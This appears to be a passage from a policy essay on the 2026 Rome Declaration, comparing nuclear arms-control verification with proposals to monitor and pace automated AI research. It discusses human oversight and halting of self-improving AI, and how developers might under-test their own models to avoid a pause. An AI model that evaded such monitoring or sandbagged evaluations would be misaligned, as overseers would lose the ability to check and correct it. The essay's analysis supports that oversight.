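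The verb "enable" in the passage on a slowdown lets a government comply by funding research on verification while its companies speed up. Building the mechanisms first is defensible, since a slowdown that nobody can check favours whoever cheats. But the signatories set no deadline for building them, which matters if automated research is close.

### How close automated AI research is

In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It wrote of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet". Its model Claude had by then written more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports doubts about the warning.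 The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how close AI is to improving itself, since a person may still have decided what the code was for.

OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or pause a system.

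A follow-up in November measured the progress. In October, agents working without help finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

The length of a task seems to affect agents' success less than the kind of work does. If each long task in these two rows were just two short ones back to back, with independent chances of success, agents should have finished about 21% of the long tasks in October (0.46²) and 5% in March. They did much better both times. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. All of these rates are OpenAI's own estimates for tasks its researchers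 chose to hand over, so they probably overstate the agents' ability.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still regards people as central to AI development, although some of its researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

An outside check at Anthropic is harder to interpret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to the company and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

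The Council on Foreign Relations published a much more extreme forecast, that self-improvement would cut the time needed for innovation "from months to literally seconds". An AI system could write a design that quickly but would still have to train its successor, which takes weeks on many thousands of chips.

Fully automated research had therefore not arrived by December 2026, and the Rome clause does not yet stop anyone's current work. But there may be little time to negotiate a treaty before that changes. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher falls 20 months after the Rome ceremony. New START took about 21 months from the first round of talks to entry into force, even though the two governments had decades of practice in negotiating such treaties.

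### Statements about AI alone

Opponents of rapid AI development had issued collective statements of their own before the Rome assembly, and they asked for very different things.

| Statement | Demand | Signatories | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | Not mentioned |
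| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The world treats the risk of extinction from AI as a priority | Several hundred researchers and executives | A comparison |
| Red-lines call, September 2025 | Governments agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026 | More than 200 at its launch, including several laureates | An example of where limits might apply |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met | More than 850 in the first days | Not mentioned |
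| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government supports work on tools for pacing AI | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies | Not mentioned |
| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Shared mechanisms for a slowdown; no unmonitored, fully automated self-improvement | More than 200 adopted it; over a dozen laureates signed | A separate principle, and part of another |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the pause letter. The letter's signatories named a model and a minimum period, so anyone could see that the labs had ignored them. The institute acknowledges this in its *Statement* (2026). Two months after the letter, researchers and executives signed a single sentence that ranked extinction from AI with "pandemics and nuclear war". It called for no specific action, which helps explain why the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and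 Google DeepMind signed it but not the pause letter.

Maria Ressa, who later spoke at the Rome ceremony, announced the red-lines call at the United Nations. Signatories included the biochemist Jennifer Doudna and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Newser's *Nobel Laureates Demand 'Red Lines' on AI* notes that the signatories proposed no exact rules but wanted negotiations on issues such as autonomous weapons, self-replicating AI and the use of AI in nuclear warfare. In early December, less than a month before the signatories' deadline, governments had announced no agreement on red lines.

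A month after that call, other signatories came closest to asking for a halt. They wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". Digital Watch's headline, *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*, makes this sound temporary, but neither condition has a date, and a government opposed to superintelligence could keep saying indefinitely that the consensus was not broad enough. Rome's signatories took the opposite approach to the burden of proof. They would allow even automated self-improvement if somebody can monitor and stop it, without requiring public support.

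"Pacing the Frontier" is the text most similar to the Rome Declaration. Clarke dates it to 29 July, but SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported it a day earlier, with 1,134 signatories. akrolsmir's copy of that day's list, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, nearly a quarter of the total. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark later counted about 1,337 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

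In the letter reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" but that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Like the Rome signatories, they wanted to be able to slow down later, but they asked only Washington for help and included no rule about what companies must not do in the meantime. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording, which would have given it a chance to keep the request for regulation mild.

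The statement did not mention nuclear weapons, but signatories did in their own remarks. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", and a colleague compared the race to the Manhattan Project. These AI texts mention nuclear war, if at all, as a comparison or one item on a list, and only the Rome signatories asked for nuclear weapons to be eliminated.

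### How inspectors counted missiles

Until it expired, New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each country to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The two governments checked compliance in several overlapping ways.

Twice a year, each side gave the other a full list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations. Every missile and bomber carried its own identifying number, and each side had to report when it moved, built or scrapped one. Each side also watched the other by satellite, and both had promised not to hide anything from the satellites. Each could then make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only weapons out of service.

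At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads sat on each missile. The inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened its front end so the inspectors could count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads first to hide their design. One inspection covered a tiny part of the arsenal, but a government that lied about many missiles could not know which one the inspectors would choose.

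The treaty did not cover warheads in storage or any short-range weapons, and it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, since Russia refused them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following year. Verification depended on consent throughout and did not force a government to keep the agreement, but it gave the other side time to react if that government stopped.

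### What inspectors could count in AI

An AI agreement could use some of the same methods, because training the strongest models still takes equipment that is large and expensive.

| Object of the count | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | How much training an owner could do | What the chips are computing, and chips bought secretly |
| Data centres | Where a large training run could take place | A run split between several smaller sites |
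| Electricity | Whether a site is busy | Whether it is training a new model or serving customers |
| Test results | What a model did under test | Models the developer does not submit, and abilities the test fails to bring out |

The first three would help an inspector find large training runs more than smaller ones. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip on sale since 2022, does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. To reach 10²⁶ in three months, a developer would need about 32,000 of these chips, and the site would be hard to hide because it would draw some 45 megawatts. A run a tenth as large needs about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, so its site would look like an ordinary data centre.

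Developers have since shown that they can reach the frontier with smaller training runs. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, often far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A treaty with Biden's threshold would have missed most of that year's Claude models. A lower threshold would cover more models but also many more sites, most of them doing nothing dangerous, and governments would have to keep lowering it as training methods improved.

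Better methods are also impossible to count. An AI researcher with a clever idea can get a stronger model from the same chips, whereas a missile designer still has to build a new missile. Inspectors also can't count copies of a finished model, which fits on a few disks.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way round part of this. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of how it had trained the model. Inspectors could pick some chips at random, read the snapshots, and rerun short stretches of the training to check the record. This resembles picking one missile to inspect at a base. It requires chips that the owner cannot tamper with and a way for inspectors to rerun the work without learning trade secrets. Covers on the warheads were a cheap way to protect secrets during missile inspections, but AI has no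 equally simple safeguard, as METR's experience at Anthropic illustrates.

Another approach uses tests of AI models, rather than controls on equipment, to decide when to stop. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses that line of work and tells the others, who pause similar work too. They resume once they have suitable safeguards. In an early survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But a developer has to report its own model's failure, knowing that this will stop its project, so it may be tempted to test less thoroughly.

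Outside evaluators working inside the company could reduce that temptation. Amodei wants a law to require them and to give them access like that of employees. The law would also require risk assessments, audits, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier development. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations. They would track how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee those systems, and how the company divides its computing power.

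The first of these measurements bears directly on the Rome Declaration's clause, because a ban on full automation requires a way to tell when automation is complete. Evaluators working inside a company could see far more than a satellite can, but they would need the company's permission to be there, and it could restrict what they publish. Chinese and American laboratories also seem unlikely to admit each other's evaluators soon.

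### A limit on how well a model predicts text

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed that labs promise not to take their models past "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", until they understand and can monitor them better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which it learns to do in the first stage of training. If the model gave the actual next piece of text the probability *p*, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, and a model that predicted perfectly would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

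OpenAI published its own scores at the same time. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the company's latest models below 0.8. Stanciuc calls these numbers perplexity, but perplexity cannot be less than 1, so they are presumably losses.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that developers should have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. They also wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is the same condition the Rome Declaration sets. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*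 that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. New START could not have worked without defined limits and an agreement on who would check them.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He values loss as a research tool because it lets a lab forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But he writes that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system of pacing would have to make up for them. One drawback is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds.

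Lorica's objection about the second stage is strong. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss. On an index of capabilities, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o only 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have treated them the same. It would also encourage labs to put more effort into the second stage, which has its own alignment problems.

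Pachocki wrote "other measurements", so his proposal can accommodate this. A limit could combine loss, test results and the share of research that AI systems do. More measures would leave fewer ways to cheat but more to argue about, and governments that distrust each other have usually preferred to count something simple. The exchange's one clear benefit so far is that it revealed secret work. Anthropic's chart includes three unreleased models from August, September and November, the last of them considerably stronger than any model the company sells.

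### What governments have done so far

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the only international body that the Rome signatories endorse by name. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over American opposition. The panel summarises research every year but does not recommend policies. It could help governments agree on how close automated research is, but it has no power to carry out inspections. Its mandate covers only non-military AI, so it cannot examine AI in nuclear command.

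On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Donald Trump signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may risk little more than embarrassment, so a rival could not safely rely on that commitment and slow down.

The administration had already held back particular models. By late July, Nolan reports, Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks because of export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. A government can therefore hold up a release at short notice, but doing so slows research much less, because a company can keep training models and using them internally while it waits for permission to sell them. Nolan also notes that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency, which would make it hard for another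 country to treat such restrictions as part of a joint slowdown.

### The case against slowing down

Some critics, including the Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet policy scholars, dispute that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Even if they are right, a slowdown could still make sense. AI research that ran faster than people could check it would be a problem even without an all-powerful system, as the breach at Hugging Face was.

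A more serious objection is that progress may build up during a pause and arrive all at once when it ends. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling roughly threefold a year. If methods kept improving at that rate during a two-year ban on larger training runs, a lab could get about nine times as much out of the same chips when the ban ended. Kaplan raises a version of this objection against limits on loss, since a lab waiting at the limit could use the time to improve its training methods. Governments could reduce the danger by allowing progress in small steps, each after a safety check, and by not fixing an end date, but they would find it much harder to stop people from thinking of better methods.

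Delay would also lead to deaths if advanced AI would bring the medical advances its developers expect. Suppose it would prevent ten million deaths a year, about a sixth of all deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, a year's delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by 0.12 percentage points. Most people who take the catastrophe seriously would expect a well-run slowdown to reduce the risk by more than that, but someone who thinks a slowdown would only hand the lead to less careful developers would expect it to increase the risk. The argument therefore depends more on whether a slowdown would work than on how bad the catastrophe would be.

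A government that slowed the industry sharply could also hurt millions of savers, since roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios. That makes a slowdown politically difficult, but it has little bearing on whether the present speed is safe.

The most common objection in Washington concerns China. American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would let Chinese developers, whose open models are closing the gap, take the lead. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic accepted this point in June when it made a pause conditional on an agreement among "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". Amodei later answered that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills in Congress, including one on chip security.

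These two answers are in tension. Restricting China's access to chips would make it safer for American companies to slow down by themselves, but it would also give Beijing a reason to see any talk of a joint slowdown as a way to keep China behind. Chinese developers would have to open their data centres to inspection while Washington was trying to keep them from getting chips to put there. American negotiators could offer to relax the restrictions in return for inspections, much as the superpowers traded limits on one kind of missile for limits on another, but chips sold to China under such a deal would keep working if the deal later collapsed.

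## Who speaks, and with what authority

People who sign an appeal can ask to be heard because they know more about a danger than others do, helped to create it, or have earned moral respect. In 1955 Russell and the Mainau laureates relied on all three. The Rome assembly included laureates with moral standing, and nuclear specialists and AI researchers who knew the subject. But its declaration names none of them, so readers cannot tell whose judgement each demand reflects.

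### Knowledge, guilt and conscience in 1955

Russell relied mostly on other people's expert knowledge. He and his co-signatories wrote that experts' views of a hydrogen-bomb war did not depend on their politics, only on how much they knew, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". Edward Teller complicates this claim. He had done as much as anyone to make the American hydrogen bomb work, so he knew more about it than any of the eleven signatories, but he wanted more and better bombs. He could have accepted everything Russell said about the damage and still thought that threatening such damage would prevent a war.

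The 2024 survey of forecasts gives some support to Russell's observation. The nuclear experts generally thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than the superforecasters did. The experts may be gloomier because they know more, or because people who already worry about nuclear war are more likely to become nuclear experts.

Few of the eleven signatories could speak as makers of the bomb. Rotblat had worked on it, and Joliot-Curie's team had shown in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was possible. Neither Russell nor Einstein contributed to the Manhattan Project, as UChicago News points out, but in 1939 Einstein had signed the letter alerting President Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible. In November 1954 he told Linus Pauling that signing it had been a great mistake. The manifesto does not mention the letter. When Russell asks readers to act, he does not rely on the signatories'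 expertise or Nobel Prizes. They present themselves simply as human beings, whatever their country or beliefs.

The Mainau laureates emphasized responsibility much more. They wrote that they had gladly given their lives to science, believing it a path to a happier life, and now saw "with horror" that science was giving mankind the means to destroy itself. Some of them had a personal connection to the bomb. Otto Hahn had discovered nuclear fission, and when he heard about Hiroshima as a prisoner in England, he told his captors he felt responsible for the deaths. Arthur Compton, another of the first eighteen signatories, had directed the wartime laboratory in Chicago where James Franck's committee wrote its report. But Gerhard Domagk had developed an early antibacterial drug, and Paul Müller had discovered that DDT kills insects. They were no more to blame for the bomb than most people, unless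 every scientist shares responsibility for what others do with science.

The laureates who signed the 2015 Mainau declaration on climate change were more modest. They said they were speaking "not as experts in the field of climate change" but as scientists who respected and understood the scientific process. They referred governments to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which specialists assess the research.

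Their modesty was useful because two days earlier, at the same Lindau meeting, the physics laureate Ivar Giaever had given a lecture dismissing global warming as a problem. With laureates on both sides, readers could not use the prize to decide whom to believe. Unlike Giaever, the signatories could point to thousands of published studies.

### The laureates in Rome

The Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War presents the Chicago declaration of 2025 as a statement by "the undersigned Nobel Laureates and nuclear weapons policy experts". The two groups had different roles. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* describes the laureates as "a stand-in for the world's collective conscience", meeting alongside experts on the subject.

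In Rome, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly spoke only for "the participants" and claimed no expertise. It also accepted no special blame. When the participants wrote "We failed" about the early nuclear age, they meant the whole world rather than the scientists who built the bomb.

The declaration was published without a list of signatories, but the copy on The Elders' website names two, Juan Manuel Santos and Denis Mukwege. Interaksyon's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI* (2026) reports more than 200 signatories. That figure probably includes everyone who had adopted the text, since the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* counted just over a dozen laureates at the signing. Salesian Bulletin's *War and AI* (2026) reports that 30 former heads of state and government attended. The advance notice, Independent Catholic News' *World experts to discuss peace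 and AI at Castel Gandolfo*, lists 30 laureates and 30 universities but gives no figure for former leaders, so the 30 for former leaders is probably a copying error.

Reporters name eight individual laureates who took part.

| Laureate | Prize | Work that won it |
|---|---|---|
| Jody Williams | Peace, 1997 | Campaigning for a treaty against landmines |
| Muhammad Yunus | Peace, 2006 | Small loans to poor people |
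| Juan Manuel Santos | Peace, 2016 | Negotiating an end to Colombia's civil war |
| Denis Mukwege | Peace, 2018 | Treating victims of sexual violence in war |
| Maria Ressa | Peace, 2021 | Defending press freedom |
| David Gross | Physics, 2004 | The theory of the force that binds quarks |
| Brian Schmidt | Physics, 2011 | The accelerating expansion of the universe |
| Arthur McDonald | Physics, 2015 | Showing that neutrinos have mass |

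Of these eight laureates, five won the peace prize and three the physics prize, though Clarke reports that laureates in medicine and economics also came. None of the eight won for work on AI or nuclear strategy, but the peace laureates had some of the most relevant experience. Williams helped bring about a weapons ban that the United States, Russia and China refused to join, and Santos persuaded a guerrilla army to hand over its guns. The work that wins a physics prize doesn't provide comparable experience of getting armed opponents to agree.

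Most of the nuclear expertise came from people who had not won a Nobel Prize themselves. APLN (2026), a network of security specialists in Asia and the Pacific, lists four of its members as participants: Manpreet Sethi, Melissa Parke, Tong Zhao and Tatsujiro Suzuki. Parke runs the campaign that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and Zhao studies Chinese nuclear policy.

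Four people have won Nobel Prizes for work on AI, all in 2024. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the physics prize for neural networks, the method behind today's AI models. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the chemistry prize for a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. None of the four appears as an attendee in the accounts of the assembly.

Hinton comes closest to having all three grounds. He understands the technology, helped to create it, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. He has said part of him regrets his life's work, and he has signed several appeals that deal only with AI. His signature would have given the declaration's AI principles more authority than the signatures of several laureates in other fields.

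### A prize in one field and an opinion in another

Andrea Ciucci, the chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, told Taboada and Torres Fonseca that the declaration was "particularly important because it has been signed by Nobel Laureates". A reasonable argument for this is that laureates in science have been unusually good at telling strong evidence from weak. Laureates also have secure reputations and seldom need anything from a government or company, so they can say unpopular things.

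However, people who judge evidence well in their own field often judge it badly in others. Pauling was right to worry about fallout, but he later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, which clinical trials did not support. Kary Mullis, a chemistry laureate, denied that HIV causes AIDS. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades and found that the famous ones were somewhat less accurate than the others.

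The nuclear appeals themselves contain milder examples. The 104 laureates who eventually signed the 2024 Mainau Declaration endorsed its mistaken claim that nuclear arsenals have grown "ten-fold" since 1955. Gross is more certain than the specialists are that deterrence among three powers must fail.

Laureates can avoid such mistakes by passing on what specialists have found, as the 2015 signatories did. To do this, they need to recognise who the experts are but don't need to be experts themselves. This works when specialists largely agree, as they do on climate change and the medical effects of radiation. But specialists disagree about the hardest questions in the Rome text, including what would keep the peace after nuclear disarmament and how soon AI systems might do research without people, so laureates have no consensus to pass on.

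Additional signatures add less authority when the signatories rely on the same information. Suppose 15 laureates each have a 60% chance of being right about a disputed yes-or-no question. If they decide independently, the majority will be right about 79% of the time. If they all follow the same briefing, and it has a 60% chance of being right, the majority does too. The participants at Castel Gandolfo spent two days listening to the same speakers, so their agreement is closer to one opinion than to two hundred independent ones.

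Some of the declaration's demands don't depend on a forecast. Someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to order the deaths of millions doesn't need a physicist to confirm it. On such points, a laureate mainly brings publicity. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) quotes Schmidt as saying that he might reach a million people but the pope "can reach 2 billion". There are about 1.4 billion Catholics, so his figure must include many people who do not regard the pope as an authority.

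### AI companies at the assembly

Independent Catholic News lists a dozen bodies that promoted the meeting: peace groups, universities, a hospital, a journal, a Buddhist movement and similar institutions. AI companies did not organise it, but their staff came as guests and, de Carvalho reports, as speakers. Pugwash lists "AI industry representatives" separately from "AI workers concerned with the current development of AI", which suggests that some employees came on their own behalf.

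None of the accounts credits company staff with drafting or signing the declaration. The organisers wrote at least one of its sentences beforehand, but the participants as a whole adopted the text, so company staff presumably took part in approving it.

There are good reasons to include people from the AI companies. Nobody outside the companies knows how their unreleased models behave, or how often people check what they do. The Franck Report is a precedent, since only people inside the bomb project could have written it in June 1945. IPS's *From the Nuclear Age to the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that governments alone negotiated the nuclear treaties because they controlled the arsenals, whereas private companies control much of the most advanced AI.

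They also have a lot at stake, since many AI employees own shares in their companies. A developer can gain from rules that are expensive for smaller rivals, and even warning that its products may become dangerously powerful is a form of advertising.

Their testimony is more believable when it goes against their own interests. Franck and his colleagues argued against their employer's plans and could expect no reward for it. An AI researcher who admits that nobody at the company can follow what its models are doing deserves attention for the same reason. One who says the company has its models under control may be right, but has an obvious reason to say so. Unfortunately, the Rome clause on recursive self-improvement depends on this second kind of statement, because it allows fully automated research if the developer can monitor and halt it.

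The companies' presence did not stop others from criticising them. According to IPS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2026), Ressa repeatedly raised the power of a few technology companies. Yunus went further, saying the main problem with AI was "the growing concentration of wealth", not just possible job losses. None of the six principles would break up that power, perhaps because the companies had influence, the assembly ran out of time, or it failed to agree. The organisers could remove much of the suspicion of company influence by publishing the names and employers of those who worked on the text.

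On balance, the assembly was right to invite the developers, because without them it would have discussed AI with even less evidence. It would have been better still to hear them as witnesses and leave adopting the text to people who do not work for the companies it regulates.

### The pope's scientists, 1981

The Vatican had brought scientists together before to warn about nuclear war. On 7 and 8 October 1981, fourteen specialists met at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, a body that advises the pope and elects members without regard to their religion. Carlos Chagas, its Brazilian president, chaired the meeting. The fourteen included Victor Weisskopf, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bombs, and the Soviet geneticist Nikolai Bochkov.

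Their statement is almost entirely about medicine. It uses figures from an official study made two years earlier to describe a one-megaton bomb exploding over the centre of a city of about two million people. The bomb would kill 250,000 people and severely injure 500,000. If the area had 18,000 hospital beds, at most 5,000 would remain relatively undamaged, enough for 1% of the severely injured.

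The scientists then illustrate what treating one of the injured would involve with the case of a 20-year-old man who was admitted to a Boston burn unit after his car's petrol tank exploded. The hospital gave him 140 litres of plasma and 147 litres of red blood cells, and surgeons operated on him six times. He died on his 33rd day there. The scientists write that 400 such patients at once would have overwhelmed every hospital in Boston.

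They concluded that since doctors could not treat the victims of a nuclear war, prevention was the only recourse, as it is for an incurable epidemic. They wrote that their credentials did not allow them to "discuss security issues with expertise", but that they had a duty to speak up if leaders were basing their plans on false medical assumptions. This is a much clearer claim to authority than anything in the Rome text, because a government could check the medical claims and a general who talked about surviving a nuclear war would have to respond to them.

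The scientists did not quite keep to this limit. They also wanted the number of weapons "progressively reduced in a balanced way", a recommendation about security that their medical evidence does not establish. A supporter of deterrence also wants to prevent nuclear war, but thinks the weapons do so.

John Paul II (1981), in *Letter of His Holiness John Paul II to H.E. Ismat T. Kittani*, passed the findings to the president of the UN General Assembly on 14 December. He wrote "solely by reason of the spiritual and universal mission" entrusted to him, and asked for large reductions leading to the complete elimination of nuclear weapons, which the scientists had not mentioned. He also made one of their findings more alarming by dropping a qualification. They had written that radiation would cause brain damage in many of those exposed in the womb, but the pope predicted it "in huge sectors of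 the population".

The pope sent other groups of scientists to Ronald Reagan, Leonid Brezhnev, Margaret Thatcher and François Mitterrand. The group that saw Reagan included Howard Hiatt, a Harvard physician who had published an article on nuclear war called "Preventing the Last Epidemic". The group that saw Brezhnev included Jérôme Lejeune, the French geneticist who had helped discover the cause of Down's syndrome.

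The scientists came at a very bad time. On 13 December, the day before the pope's letter to the UN, Poland's Communist government had imposed martial law, and by the end of the month Reagan had announced sanctions against both Poland and the Soviet Union. Washington and Moscow could also reply that they were already trying to prevent a nuclear war, because they had opened talks in Geneva on medium-range missiles two weeks before the letter. The four governments heard the scientists, but none announced a change in its nuclear policy as a result.

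### Thirty-six academies, 1982

The next text, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Declaration on Prevention of Nuclear War* (1982), was more ambitious. Representatives of 36 scientific academies presented it to the pope on 24 September, and they openly used all three grounds of authority. As experts, they wrote that science could offer "no real defense" against the consequences of nuclear war, because a single weapon that got through could destroy a city. As people whose work had made the weapons possible, they accepted a duty to help prevent "the perversion of their achievements". They also called the danger the greatest moral issue humanity had ever faced.

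The presence of specialists shows in the academies' figures, which are consistent with one another, unlike the Mainau laureates' "ten-fold." The academies wrote that the world's 50,000 nuclear weapons had the power of a million Hiroshima bombs, or some three tons of TNT for every person on earth. A million Hiroshima bombs at 15,000 tons each equal 15 billion tons, or 3.3 tons for each of the about 4.6 billion people alive in 1982.

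This time the scientists did not disclaim expertise on security. They asked every nation to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, to end the fighting at once if anyone did use them, to negotiate verifiable reductions, and to keep observing existing agreements. The first request fell mainly on the Western allies, because Brezhnev had already made that promise for the Soviet Union in June and China had made it in 1964. The allies refused because they relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The academies partly addressed this worry by adding that excessive conventional forces also increased mistrust and the risk of war.

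The 1982 Vatican declaration accepted deterrence for the time being. It said that the "sole purpose" of nuclear weapons, while they existed, had to be to deter nuclear war, and that the ultimate goal was complete disarmament. In 2026, also at the Vatican, the Rome participants rejected the idea that lasting security could rest on fear.

The academies also asked scientists to find practical methods of arms control and religious leaders to proclaim "the grave human issues at stake". In Rome the two roles overlapped. Ciucci, a priest, valued the declaration for its laureates, while Gross, a physicist, named the pope and the Church among those whose words should move people to act, according to Vatican News. Each appealed to the other's authority, but nobody produced an equivalent of the 1981 study. A short report by specialists, for example on how AI changes the time a leader has to judge a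 warning, would have given both something firmer to appeal to.

### Russell's readers and the pope's

Russell, who was not religious, wanted an appeal that favoured no creed, whether religion, Communism or anti-Communism. He asked readers to set aside their strong feelings about such issues and think of themselves as members of a biological species. He borrowed an image from the Bible, promising a "new Paradise" to those who remembered their humanity, but readers did not have to believe in God to follow the argument.

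The churchmen at Castel Gandolfo drew on the Bible instead. Cardinal Silvano Maria Tomasi, quoted by the Salesian Bulletin, cited the encyclical's choice between "building a new Babel", where technology becomes an idol, and rebuilding Jerusalem. Ciucci recommended "the way of Nehemiah", the governor who got the people of Jerusalem to rebuild its walls together. Nehemiah is a good example of cooperation but an odd one for an unarmed peace, because in the biblical account his builders work with one hand and hold a weapon in the other.

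Little of this theology appears in the declaration, and its argument does not depend on it. The participants quote the pope's phrase about an unarmed and disarming peace, but they describe its values as "shared across religious traditions", and they end with Russell and Einstein. Non-Christian participants made the case in their own terms. Yoshiyuki Nagaoka, a leader of the Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai International, said that humanity could become "either more selfish or more compassionate", according to IPS, whose coverage the movement supported.

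A religious host has advantages. The church can repeat the message every Sunday in parishes around the world, long after news coverage ends, and it can condemn a weapon without first deciding how likely a war is. IPS points out that the Holy See has no nuclear weapons but has diplomatic relations with most states. Schmidt thought the Vatican had gathered a group that "arguably would not be possible otherwise".

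But the host was not neutral. The Holy See is a party to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and Ciucci called responding to AI and nuclear arms "a great opportunity for the Church". That interest is less worrying than a company's, because the Church doesn't sell AI, but it could still influence who is invited and which demands go into the text.

The Vatican's role also limits who will listen. Russell balanced his list between the blocs and still failed to get a signature from the Soviet Union or China. The Holy See has diplomatic relations with Taiwan but not with Beijing or North Korea. Tsinghua University in Beijing was on the advance list of participating institutions, so the assembly had at least sought Chinese scholars. But talks on nuclear weapons or a slowdown in AI would need the Chinese government, which has long been wary of the pope's influence over Catholics in China.

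## What such appeals have achieved

The best evidence that an appeal by scientists eventually changed nuclear policy comes from the Pugwash conferences. Soviet scientists who attended them probably helped persuade their government to limit missile defences in 1972, though nobody can show that it wouldn't have done so without them. The evidence for other appeals is weaker. The Rome Declaration has had little visible effect outside the press and the organisations that took part, but five months is too short to judge it.

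### Four routes to influence

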